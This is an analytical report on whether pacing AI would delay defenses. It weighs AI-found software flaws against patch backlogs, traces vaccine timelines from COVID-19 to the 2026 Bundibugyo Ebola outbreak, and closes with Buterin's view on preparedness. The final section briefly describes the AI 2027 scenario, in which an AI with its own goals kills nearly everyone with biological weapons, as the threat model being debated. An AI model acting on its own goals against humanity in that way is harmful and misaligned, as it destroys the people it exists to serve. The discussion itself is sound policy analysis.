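Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. A hospital's technicians often don't know there is anything to install until someone publishes an advisory, a notice in a shared catalogue that identifies the flaw and the versions affected. At the May count, about 95% of the reported flaws had no advisory. Once published, an advisory takes time to reach the databases that companies rely on and the tools that scan their systems for known flaws.

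The patch must then be tested, because it can break things. A stricter check on input may reject data that used to work, and one updated component may force updates to several others. Tuskira puts testing at two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, and longer for encryption software, regulated systems and software built into devices. A single flaw may also need many updates. For example, a flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect eighteen or more separately packaged versions.

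Tuskira adds up typical durations for these stages and estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to an installed fix. The estimate is not based on tracking actual flaws through the whole process. Zou gives an industry average of 55 days to deploy a patch. The two figures are compatible if Zou's covers only the time after a patch exists, but both come from companies that profit when the gap looks long.

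An average also hides how unevenly organizations treat flaws. Tuskira gives the example of a critical flaw in nginx, a program that runs websites, at a company with 1,200 copies. After ruling out the copies that don't use the affected feature or that outsiders can't reach, the technicians have three to fix urgently. An organization that sorts its machines this way can protect the most exposed ones much sooner than you'd expect from the average, if a patch exists.

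### How many installed fixes would more findings have added?

If AI models had stopped finding flaws in open-source code for three months from late May, the total number of fixes installed by November would have been nearly the same. The maintainers already had about 1,500 reported flaws without a known patch, and at that summer's rate they would have fixed about 300 in three months. Even without the pause, most fixes for flaws found during those months would have reached users in the autumn or later.

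This holds even if many of the reports describe trivial problems. Suppose only 11% of the reports Anthropic sent without review are real vulnerabilities, the share the curl team found among its 45 reports. Then about 2,200 of the 5,087 reports would be real. Even if all 629 patches fixed real vulnerabilities, about 1,600 would remain, which is still more than a year of work at 3.2 a day.

The backlog is spread over 680 projects, though, and a maintainer of one can't easily fix flaws in another. A project with two reports waiting will run out in weeks, while another has hundreds waiting. Dividing the total backlog by the combined repair rate therefore overestimates the free period, especially for well-run projects, which keep their queues short.

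Companies that fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 79 flaws in March, 167 in April (around when it began using Mythos) and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The September total was more than open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's program in a year.

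These companies pay programmers to fix what AI finds, but the volunteers who maintain most open-source projects have no such staff. The Microsoft figures don't separate the flaws that AI found from the others, and fix counts alone can't show whether Microsoft still has many flaws left to fix. But fixes rose tenfold within six months, which is hard to explain if repair was the constraint in March. A delay to Mythos Preview would probably have meant fewer fixes at Mozilla and Microsoft in 2026, and fewer for a hospital that runs Windows to install. So the claim that finding more flaws was worth little in 2026 is well supported for open-source projects with overloaded maintainers, but poorly supported for large software vendors.

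### The flaws that matter most

Counting fixes also treats every flaw as equal. On September 15 the curl team received a report of a flaw, found by Anthropic's scanning service, that Stenberg called one of the worst in curl in a long time. It was the third flaw the team had rated "high" since 2021. They confirmed it within hours, moved the next release up by two weeks, and shipped the fix on October 14 along with fixes for 21 less severe flaws.

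curl's maintainers described themselves as close to drowning in reports, but they moved the serious flaw straight to the front of the queue. Had the scanner found it six months later, curl's users would have received the fix about six months later. Stenberg thought a successful attack very unlikely because it required many conditions to hold at once, so such a delay might have done little harm in this case.

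It is unclear whether finding the September flaw took a stronger model than Mythos Preview or only a better way of using it. In the spring, someone had run Mythos Preview on curl and found a single real vulnerability, of low severity. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Stenberg then called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He says Anthropic doesn't disclose which model its scanner uses. If finding the September flaw only took a better way of using Mythos Preview, pacing would not have delayed the discovery.

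NOVA's results suggest that present models could find many more flaws. In a test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, 93 of them unique. Nearly every model that Unit 42 tried, including freely downloadable ones, found real flaws. If capability stopped improving, running more of today's models over the same code would therefore keep finding flaws for some time. The test counted flaws but didn't show whether the weaker models found the most dangerous ones. In the Firefox comparison, a newer model came with ten times as many findings, which suggests that capability matters for at least some code, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

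### Repairs nobody counted

Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to search for those patches itself, so the true number of repairs is higher than 629. For the backlog to have stopped growing, Anthropic would have had to miss about fifteen of every sixteen repairs in the spring and about five in six over the summer and autumn. Undercounting on that scale seems unlikely, since Anthropic was looking for the patches, but a smaller error would still shorten the free period. If maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as Anthropic counted, the backlog in November would have been about a year and a half of work instead of four years.

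Publishing a patch also creates a risk. Attackers can learn from the fix roughly where the program was weak, and Zou says they don't need the newest AI model to do it. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch then becomes easier to attack. Stenberg accepted a similar risk in October, when the curl team began handling minor flaws in public to share the work with more people. He acknowledged that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, so the team still keeps serious flaws private until a fix is ready.

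When a hospital takes 55 days to install a patch, finding another flaw in its software can harm the hospital before it helps. If no attacker would have found the flaw in that time, the hospital was safer before the patch came out. If an attacker already knew of the flaw, only the patch will fix it. Finding more flaws helps most where users install patches quickly.

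## Finding the constraint in vaccine development, before and during COVID-19

The curl team released its fix for September's serious flaw a month after learning of it. Vaccine developers usually take more than ten years, and they spend most of that time testing a design they have already chosen. For COVID-19, the first US vaccinations came eleven months after the virus's genome was published. This suggests that an emergency can greatly speed up the later stages, although some of the speed came from research finished before the disease appeared.

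### The ordinary ten years

In the preclinical stage, a developer tests a candidate vaccine in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials, with dozens to hundreds of people, look for common side effects and early signs that the vaccine works. Phase 3 trials, which may involve thousands, test whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. Finally, the developer applies to a regulator for a license, a step labeled "registration" in the table below.

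*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) traced 605 infectious-disease vaccine candidates that companies were developing between 1998 and 2009.

| Stage | Average length in years | Chance of reaching the market from the start of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 1.50 | 7% |
| Phase 1 | 2.48 | 17% |
| Phase 2 | 2.86 | 21% |
| Phase 3 | 2.64 | 67% |
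| Registration | 1.24 | 85% |

The stages add up to about 10.7 years, with wide variation around each average. The transition probabilities in the paper's last column make sense if each one covers all the stages still to come. If each covered only a single stage, one candidate in 700 would reach the market, but the paper puts the overall rate at 6%. Under the cumulative reading, about 41% of candidates pass preclinical work, 81% pass phase 1, 31% pass phase 2, 79% pass phase 3 and 85% pass registration. Most of the candidates that fail in people fail in phase 2.

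Other estimates differ, mostly because researchers count different things. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccines, cites an analysis in which about a third of infectious-disease vaccines that entered phase 1 were eventually approved, roughly double the rate in the table. It also gives development times of 4 years for the mumps vaccine and 28 years for the chickenpox vaccine.

By Amdahl's law, faster design alone would save little time. If AI eliminated the preclinical stage, the average vaccine would take 9.2 years instead of 10.7, making development about 1.16 times as fast. The true gain would be smaller, because the preclinical stage includes animal studies that faster design doesn't remove. On the other hand, Pronker and colleagues warn that their records leave out some early work, such as choosing candidates by computer. In the cost model in *Developing new health technologies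 for neglected diseases*, preclinical work on a simple vaccine takes 3.4 years and the three trial phases take 6.1 years. Even in that model, removing all the preclinical work would make development only about 1.6 times as fast.

Better designs could matter much more by failing less often. A candidate that fails in phase 2 has taken almost seven years on average by the end of that phase, and a company with nothing else in development then has to start again. If candidates passed phase 2 62% of the time instead of 31%, the same number of starting candidates would yield twice as many vaccines, although no stage would be any shorter. (Twice as many would also need phase 3 trials, which are by far the most expensive.)

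The room for improvement depends on the disease. In the cost model, 46% of simple vaccines pass phase 2, compared with 22% of complex ones and 5% of those classed as unprecedented. Multiplying the success rates for every stage through phase 3 gives about one success per 11 simple candidates, 35 complex ones or 240 unprecedented ones. An AI system that could predict which unprecedented candidates would work would be far more valuable than one that produced the same candidates faster.

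### Where computers have helped

The best-documented computer methods work at the first stage of vaccine development. In reverse vaccinology, software searches a pathogen's genetic and protein data for antigens, the pieces the immune system might learn to recognize. *Advances of Reverse Vaccinology for mRNA Vaccine Design against SARS-CoV-2* (da Silva, Campos and colleagues, 2023) says that these methods speed up finding and refining antigens, which can take a long time.

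Researchers also use computers to design tiny protein particles that display pieces of a virus to the immune system. According to *Protein nanoparticle vaccines induce potent neutralizing antibody responses against MERS-CoV*, one such platform has produced a licensed COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers then used it to make a vaccine against Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a related coronavirus. The MERS vaccine protected mice but had not reached human trials when they published in 2024.

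A computer-designed vaccine can be licensed, but it has to pass the same human trials as any other. The design methods rely on specialized programs, which laboratories could keep using and improving during a slowdown, because most pacing proposals aim at general-purpose models. Better general-purpose models might still help scientists choose candidates that are less likely to fail, or take over some of the work of running a trial. Moulange suspects that late access to new models has already led to the loss of some countermeasures, which suggests that general-purpose models matter too. But showing that AI has lowered the failure rate would take years of results from human trials, because the failures happen in phase 2.

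### From genome to vaccination in 2020

The virus that causes COVID-19 enters human cells using a protein on its surface called the spike. Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a strand of genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make the spike. The immune system then learns to recognize it.

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 10 or 11, depending on the account. Within 24 hours, researchers used a computer to adapt an existing spike design to the new virus, without further laboratory checks. According to Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days*, Moderna had its final sequence by January 13.

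| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days after the final design |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Moderna finalizes its sequence | 0 |
| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| July 27 | Moderna's phase 3 trial begins | 196 |
| December 14 | First US vaccinations outside trials | 336 |

Moderna gave the dates for the first batch and the first dose. Phase 2 began in May, between the first dose and the large trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized two vaccines in December, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

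Designing Moderna's vaccine took about three days out of almost a year. A tool that produced the sequence instantly would have brought the first vaccinations forward by three days at most. Moderna had made the vaccine by February 7, and 311 days passed before Americans outside the trials began receiving any COVID-19 vaccine.

Nearly all of that time went into testing whether the vaccines were safe and worked. Before starting phase 3, Moderna needed phase 1 results from after the second injection, a safety report from phase 2, and animal studies (Moderna, 2020). The animal studies had to show that the vaccine protected against infection and did not make the disease worse in vaccinated animals, a problem called enhanced disease.

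### The emergency power and its standard

*Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the government allow the use of unlicensed medical products in an emergency. This power is called emergency use authorization (EUA). The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify it, based on a public health emergency, a heightened risk of attack with a biological weapon, or one of a few similar grounds. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough, so the secretary can act before anybody falls ill.

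The government may then authorize a product if it concludes that

1. the disease or agent can be serious or life-threatening,
2. it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective",
3. the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and
4. no adequate, approved alternative is available.

FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) contrasts the "may be effective" standard for emergency use with the strict proof of safety and efficacy that the FDA requires for ordinary approval. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) cite the FDA's 2017 guidance, which says that the emergency standard requires a lower level of evidence. The law also lets officials relax manufacturing rules. Recipients must be told that the product is authorized only for an emergency and that they can refuse it. An authorization ends when the emergency declaration ends, unless the government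 revokes it sooner.

For COVID-19, the health secretary made the declaration covering drugs and vaccines on March 27, 2020, more than eight months before the first vaccinations, so a lack of legal power did not delay the vaccines.

On a loose reading of the law, the FDA might have authorized a vaccine in the summer, when phase 1 results showed that it produced antibodies and seemed safe. The agency set a much higher bar because officials expected to give the vaccine to millions of healthy people. Its October guidance called for a median of two months' follow-up after the final injection and at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the guidance made authorization before the presidential election unlikely.

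FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), a later version of the guidance, set out the rest of the agency's requirements. Developers needed at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". The vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases by the trial's best estimate, and the low end of the margin of error had to be above 30%. Developers also had to follow well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month to check for serious side effects. The five severe placebo cases helped reviewers check for enhanced disease by letting them compare severe cases in the vaccine and placebo groups.

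That October, two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), defended the two-month rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They explained that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give reviewers time to see and assess them. It would also give an early sign of whether protection was fading, since the antibodies that appear first peak within about a month. They thought a shorter period could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization.

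The two-month rule probably set the earliest possible date. Moderna expected to take three months to enroll 30,000 volunteers from late July, with about four weeks between injections. If people joined at a steady rate, the middle volunteer would have enrolled in mid-September, received a second injection in mid-October, and reached two months of follow-up in mid-December. The actual schedule evidently ran a little faster. By autumn, design had long since stopped being the constraint, and the remaining delay was the time needed for follow-up.

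### What each measure saved

In May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to make COVID-19 vaccines available sooner. The Government Accountability Office, which audits government programs for Congress, reviewed it in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Developers sped up several stages, and the time saved is easier to judge one stage at a time.

COVID-19 vaccine developers saved time by overlapping their trial phases. Companies normally finish one phase, study the results and then prepare the next. One company told GAO that it might ordinarily spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3. In 2020 the review took three weeks, which saved about five months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1.

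Companies also ran some animal studies alongside human trials instead of before them. At least half had not completed certain animal studies when phase 1 began, and they relied on data from other vaccines made with the same technology. One already had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies, so it saw no need for new ones. Another skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

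The companies began large-scale production while the trials were still running, and the government took on some of the financial risk. Companies normally have good reason to wait for the results, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless and, by Pronker and colleagues' estimate, about a third of candidates entering phase 3 never reach the market.

Early production saved time after authorization, because doses were ready when the FDA authorized the vaccines, but it did not bring authorization any sooner. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had contracted to supply by the end of March. GAO did not estimate how much later those doses would have come if production had started in December. The delay would probably have been months, since even with the early start, manufacturers struggled to find factories that could fill vials, and one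 facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Production was therefore the binding constraint from that winter until demand began to run short later in 2021.

**Authorizing before licensing.** Krause and Gruber say that the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine. An authorization required two, so it saved at least four months, plus any extra time that the fuller application and review would have taken. On the rough schedule above, six months of follow-up would have pushed the first vaccinations from December to April. Moderna's *Presentations and publications* lists an overview of its license application dated February 4, 2022, nearly 14 months after its authorization. That gap may overstate the time saved, because Moderna had less reason to hurry once people could get the vaccine.

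The measurable savings add up to about nine months, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived almost ten years sooner than average. Much of the rest probably came from shorter waits, which are harder to measure. The averages in Pronker and colleagues' table include time spent waiting for money, volunteers and decisions. In 2020, governments paid and volunteers were plentiful.

The spread of COVID-19 also sped up the trials. A phase 3 trial can't finish until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. According to *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), from NIAID, the US government's infectious disease institute, researchers planned to use infection data to prioritize recruiting at sites near places with many cases. Without an outbreak, a vaccine could be ready for phase 3 but there could be no way to run the trial, because too few volunteers would be infected.

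High efficacy also helped. Moderna's trial could detect a vaccine that prevented 60% of cases, and both authorized vaccines prevented about 95%. If 40 people in the placebo group fall ill, a 50% effective vaccine leaves about 20 cases in a vaccinated group of the same size. A 95% effective vaccine leaves two, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. Amodei's point that stronger drugs can go through smaller trials therefore applies to vaccines. But a better vaccine design could not have shortened the two months of safety follow-up.

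The comparison with the usual ten years is also somewhat unfair, because it is between the average vaccine and the fastest ones. Of the six vaccines that Operation Warp Speed supported, two had authorization by the end of January 2021. Three were still in phase 3, and the sixth, from Sanofi and GSK, hadn't started phase 3.

### What the developers still had to do

COVID-19 vaccine developers still ran large efficacy trials. Moderna randomly assigned participants to receive either the vaccine or a saltwater placebo, without telling them which. An independent board reviewed the data at scheduled meetings and could recommend stopping the trial.

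All six companies also collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before giving the vaccine to thousands, as they would have in normal times. The FDA still checked the factories and the trial data, and it expected to discuss each vaccine at a public meeting of an outside advisory committee. It asked developers to continue their trials after authorization and to keep comparing vaccinated people with the placebo group for as long as feasible.

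Extra money or computing power can't shorten most of the work that remained. If a side effect takes six weeks to appear, reviewers have to wait six weeks to see it. AI might reduce a trial's paperwork or help choose where to run it. But if the FDA keeps the two-month rule in the next pandemic, phase 3 will take at least two months for a new vaccine, or about three if the vaccine requires two injections four weeks apart, even if every volunteer joins on the first day.

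The FDA could relax the rule for a deadlier disease. The law requires a product's benefits to outweigh its risks, and people would accept more uncertainty about a vaccine if the disease killed a third of those infected. If the testing stages shrank to a few weeks, design would take up a larger share of the total time, so delaying it would matter more.

### What was ready before January 2020

The spike protein changes shape when it fuses with a cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape the spike has before fusion, but the protein tends to flip into the later shape. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (Pallesen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes how to hold the MERS spike in its earlier shape by replacing some of its amino acids with proline, which makes the protein stiffer at those points. Cells made much more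 of the altered protein, and it provoked strong antibodies. A 2019 review, *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, reports that the stabilized spike produced broader and more potent antibodies than the unmodified one.

The group at the National Institutes of Health that worked on Moderna's vaccine had already been testing this approach. *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020), Columbia University's notice for a talk by the group's lead coronavirus scientist, describes how they used MERS as a practice case for a "plug and play" method. They hoped to learn how to make a vaccine against one member of a virus family and then adapt it quickly to another. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) credited this preparation in the title of their paper on the COVID-19 vaccine, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*. Pfizer's vaccine used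 the same stabilizing change, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, a 2026 review.

The mRNA technology was also further along than its lack of licensed products suggested. Flagship Pioneering, an investor in Moderna, records in its *Moderna timeline* that the company published phase 1 results in 2019 for vaccines against two influenza strains that might cause a pandemic. Moderna also had early human results for a vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common infection. These trials gave it experience with the technology in people, and regulators let developers reuse such knowledge. All six companies that GAO surveyed said experience with their platforms supported steps they would normally carry out separately for each vaccine.

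A ready defense is one that people have designed and tested enough to use quickly in an emergency. Nobody had one against COVID-19 in January 2020, but researchers had a spike design that needed only small changes, a way to manufacture it, and some evidence that people could tolerate vaccines of this type.

### Was design ever the constraint?

Supporters of the slow-adoption argument can say that the world had a COVID-19 vaccine in January and needed until December to find out that it worked. MERS is an even better example for them. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, published in 2026, states that no MERS vaccine has been approved, almost nine years after the stabilized spike appeared. If the stabilized spike had been designed two years later, MERS patients would be no worse off so far.

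MERS has caused 2,627 confirmed infections since 2012, 947 of them fatal. Saudi Arabia had nine recent cases in 2025. A company that wanted to test a MERS vaccine the way Moderna tested its own would struggle to find enough infections for the trial, and it would have few customers afterwards. The constraint for MERS is therefore testing and demand, and faster vaccine design would do little about either.

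Critics reply that design took days in 2020 only because scientists had already solved the hard part in earlier work on MERS and mRNA. The table leaves out that work because it counts from January 13. This matters for pacing because better AI would presumably help most with that kind of work. The short time from the genome to the vaccine sequence therefore doesn't show that delaying upstream research would do little harm.

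Both readings fit the dates, and the effect of a delay would have depended on its length. The MERS paper came out in August 2017, about 29 months before the COVID-19 genome. If slower research had delayed it by two years, to August 2019, scientists would still have had the design when they needed it. If the delay had been three years, the paper would have come out in August 2020, after Moderna's phase 3 trial began.

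The researchers used part of the 29-month margin to test the stabilized spike with their plug-and-play method, so a delay to the first paper would have left less time for that work. The margin for mRNA was probably smaller, since Moderna published its influenza results only in 2019. Nobody could have known the size of either margin at the time, because nobody knew when the next coronavirus would arrive.

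Without the stabilized spike, developers might still have had a vaccine. They could have used the unmodified spike, which provoked weaker antibodies in the MERS work, and the vaccine might still have cleared the FDA's 50% bar. Or they could have tried to stabilize the new spike from scratch during the emergency. The vaccine would then have been weaker, later, or both. The loss would have been larger than the three days that design took in 2020, but it is hard to say by how much.

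The constraint on an HIV vaccine, unlike a MERS vaccine, was early research. About one in eight of the projects that Pronker and colleagues traced targeted HIV, and those in preclinical development had about a 2% chance of success. No HIV project had moved from phase 3 to an application for a license. Nobody had made a working HIV vaccine, so regulators were not holding one up. Where scientists do not yet know what a vaccine should show the immune system, delaying tools that could help them find out would postpone the vaccine by about as long as the delay lasts.

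In a future outbreak, the harm from having delayed AI therefore depends heavily on whether the virus resembles one that scientists have already studied. If it is another coronavirus, they can probably adapt a stabilized spike in days, with or without better AI, and then wait for the trials. If it belongs to a family with no such design to adapt, or if someone has engineered it to escape existing vaccines, the design could take months or years. Better AI might shorten that considerably, but only if it was available when scientists did the preparatory work, or at the latest when the outbreak began.

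## Checking whether ready defenses are used in other emergencies

COVID-19 may be a poor guide to other emergencies because governments paid for almost everything, volunteers were plentiful, and the virus resembled ones scientists had already studied. Ebola is a useful comparison, since health workers have faced several outbreaks with very different amounts of preparation. Several related viruses cause the disease, and a vaccine against one may not work against another.

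### A vaccine that waited nine years

The vaccine rVSV-ZEBOV is a live virus altered to carry a surface protein from the Zaire species of Ebola. Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory created it within three years of hiring its lead scientist in 1999. *Live attenuated recombinant vaccine protects nonhuman primates against Ebola and Marburg viruses* (July 2005) called it "highly efficacious" in monkeys. The first human trials began in October 2014.

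Herder, Graham and Gold (2020) traced those years in *From discovery to delivery*, using more than 1,600 pages of Canadian government records. At first no company wanted the vaccine, because few people who might need it could pay. In 2006 the laboratory's scientists got money from a Canadian biosecurity program to make doses pure enough for use in people. The budget, including contributions in kind, was 5.9 million Canadian dollars over about seven years. By 2010 the scientists who had led the early work had left, and the laboratory considered canceling the project, which survived because Judie Alimonti, who was on a limited-term contract, volunteered to run it. The German manufacturer failed twice before it delivered 1,350 doses in June 2013.

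A small US company had licensed the vaccine in 2010 and promised to develop it. Herder and colleagues found that the company filed none of the progress reports it owed and finished none of the experiments in its plan. They argue that handing the vaccine to a company probably slowed its development. Their evidence comes mostly from the government's side, so it may miss some of the company's work. However, the company had not started a human trial when the epidemic began.

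In March 2014, Guinea reported dozens of Ebola deaths. The epidemic that followed in West Africa infected more than 28,000 people and killed at least 11,000. A company developing an Ebola vaccine had received about $9.7 million from the US government in the six years before 2014, and it received $119 million over the next three. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Roll-Out of the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP Zaire ebolavirus* credits the vaccine doses made before the epidemic with allowing human trials to start so quickly.

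The emergency therefore made more money available, and the vaccine took about ten months to go from its first human trial to evidence that it worked.

The doses arrived 16 months before the first human trials. If a slower design stage had pushed every later step back by a year, they would have arrived in June 2014, still in time for those trials. With a two-year delay, there would have been none to test until June 2015, when cases were already running out. But the project spent much of the time between 2002 and 2013 waiting for money and a manufacturer. With steadier funding, the laboratory could probably have made up some of a two-year delay in the design. Without steadier funding, even a one-year delay might have led someone to cancel the project.

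### How the Guinea trial worked

By early 2015 the Ebola epidemic was shrinking, which made it harder to test a vaccine. Only about 0.13% of people in the three worst-affected countries caught the disease over the whole epidemic. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 unvaccinated people chosen at random would have had about four cases among them.

Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, describe a way around this. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, together called a ring. They randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. They counted only cases that began at least ten days after assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect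 them.

None of the 2,119 immediately vaccinated people fell ill in that period, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 100%). The independent monitors stopped the delayed vaccinations in July 2015, although the interim result had narrowly missed the statistical threshold set in advance. They also doubted that the team could find many more rings, since new cases were becoming rare.

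Uptake was imperfect even during a deadly epidemic. In the immediate rings, about a third of the eligible people did not consent.

The result came too late to do much for West Africa, but it helped in later outbreaks. By November 2018, health workers had given the vaccine to more than 42,000 people in a new outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They had been slower in an earlier outbreak there that year, when, *Catching Chances* reports, vaccination began only after 31 of the 38 confirmed cases had been found. The vaccine still had no license, so health workers gave it under special rules for unapproved products.

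### Four days in Uganda, six months in Congo

On January 30, 2025, Uganda confirmed an outbreak of the Sudan species of Ebola, which had no approved vaccine. Researchers had a trial ready in four days, a speed that WHO's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches in Uganda* calls unprecedented for a randomized vaccine trial in an emergency. During a 2022 outbreak of the same virus, Uganda had set up a system for testing candidate vaccines, according to MyJoyOnline. This preparation removed nearly all of the delay before the trial, but a trial also needs cases, and health officials had confirmed only three when vaccination started.

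The next outbreak was much larger. In May 2026, the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus began spreading in Congo. The World Health Organization heard of an unknown, often fatal illness on May 5, but confirming the cause took ten more days, according to Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026). Congo declared the outbreak on May 15. By November 29, it had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

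Scientists had no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo, but they could make one quickly. The University of Oxford adapted a vaccine technology it had used before, and its partner, the Serum Institute of India, made doses within two weeks, before anyone knew whether they would work. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* reports a stockpile of 620,000 doses. The first volunteer received a dose on July 24, and the vaccine entered an efficacy trial in Congo on November 30.

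Measured in days, this is remarkably close to Moderna's schedule in 2020. The table also shows the other vaccines.

| Vaccine and outbreak | What was ready at the start | Wait for an efficacy trial |
|---|---|---|
| rVSV-ZEBOV, West Africa, 2014 | Success in monkeys; 1,350 doses fit for use in people | About a year from Guinea's report |
| Moderna, COVID-19, 2020 | A stabilized spike design; experience with mRNA | 196 days from the final design |
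| Sudan virus candidate, Uganda, 2025 | A candidate and a system for testing it | 4 days from confirmation |
| rVSV-ZEBOV, Congo, 2026 | A licensed vaccine for a related virus; a stockpile | 164 days from the declaration |
| Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine, Congo, 2026 | A tested way of making vaccines | 199 days from the declaration |

The similarity suggests that COVID-19's fast start was repeatable. With a familiar technology, developers can apparently reach a first human dose in a little over two months and an efficacy trial in about six and a half months. That was still slow compared with the epidemic in Congo. Vaccine results will probably arrive in 2027, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026), a Reuters report.

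The Oxford vaccine was evidently held up because nobody had taken a Bundibugyo vaccine through early human trials in advance, not because it took long to design. In a statement carried by allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026), Congo's incident manager for the response complained that for years "we had a vaccine for Zaire Ebola, but nothing for Bundibugyo". If someone had done those early trials, the efficacy trial might have started in the summer.

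This might not have been enough. The licensed vaccine, now sold as Ervebo, had years of safety data and an emergency stockpile, yet it entered the trial only 35 days before the Oxford vaccine. The main problem was that nobody knew whether a Zaire vaccine would protect people against Bundibugyo. Laboratory and animal results suggested that it might give some protection. On August 7, Gavi (2026) welcomed a recommendation from WHO's advisers to test it, and said its safety record made it suitable to go straight into phase 3. Later that month, the stockpile's managers released 20,000 doses for the trial and 50,000 for health workers (allAfrica, *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*). The trial vaccinated its first volunteer on October 26 (Epicentre, *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC*, 2026).

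If an AI model could have reliably predicted whether a vaccine for one species protects against another, officials could have decided about Ervebo in May. No such model seems to have existed, and officials would have needed good reason to trust one. Still, such a model could have shortened a downstream stage.

Existing drugs were tested faster than the vaccines, since a treatment trial doesn't have to wait for its volunteers to catch the disease. By late November more than 1,000 patients had joined a trial of an antibody treatment and the antiviral remdesivir, and its joint lead hoped for results before Christmas. But the trial needed more patients than planned, because only 21% of its participants were dying, compared with about half of patients in the wider outbreak. The care that trial patients received probably explains part of the difference, and the lower death rate made any extra benefit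 from the drugs harder to detect.

### What emergency powers can loosen

During COVID-19, the FDA also authorized hydroxychloroquine under its emergency power, which requires only that a product "may be effective". Hydroxychloroquine was already used to treat malaria, so factories made it and doctors knew its side effects. It turned out not to work against COVID-19, so measuring only the days from proposal to authorization would wrongly count it as a success.

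Looser rules can therefore increase the number of products in use without increasing protection. In Congo, officials compromised on Ervebo by offering it to health workers, who face the greatest danger, and reserving other doses for a trial of whether it works. By November, Doctors Without Borders' *MSF calls for broader access to ERVEBO vaccine during Ebola outbreak* (2026) was arguing that more people should get it, because growing evidence suggested that it might help. The caution will have led to avoidable deaths if the trial finds strong protection, but if it finds none, wider use would have used up scarce doses and perhaps encouraged people to take risks.

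In software, the comparable emergency power is an order to install a patch. After Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used component that records what programs do, was discovered in 2021, the US government issued an emergency directive to its agencies. An order like this can shorten the weeks or months that installation usually takes, so a delay in finding flaws does the agencies more harm. But the order binds only organizations that answer to the government, so a private hospital still decides for itself when to shut down its records system for an update. The order also can't help until somebody has written a patch.

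### Buterin and Yudkowsky on preparing in advance

These cases bear on a disagreement about whether people will put defenses in place before a catastrophe. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is fairly optimistic. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he discusses a scenario in which an AI with its own goals kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve.

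Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that fast testing could cut it by a factor of 3 if infected people stayed at home, and that strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these defenses would cut transmission 18-fold, which he estimates would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease. Multiplying the factors assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone uses them.

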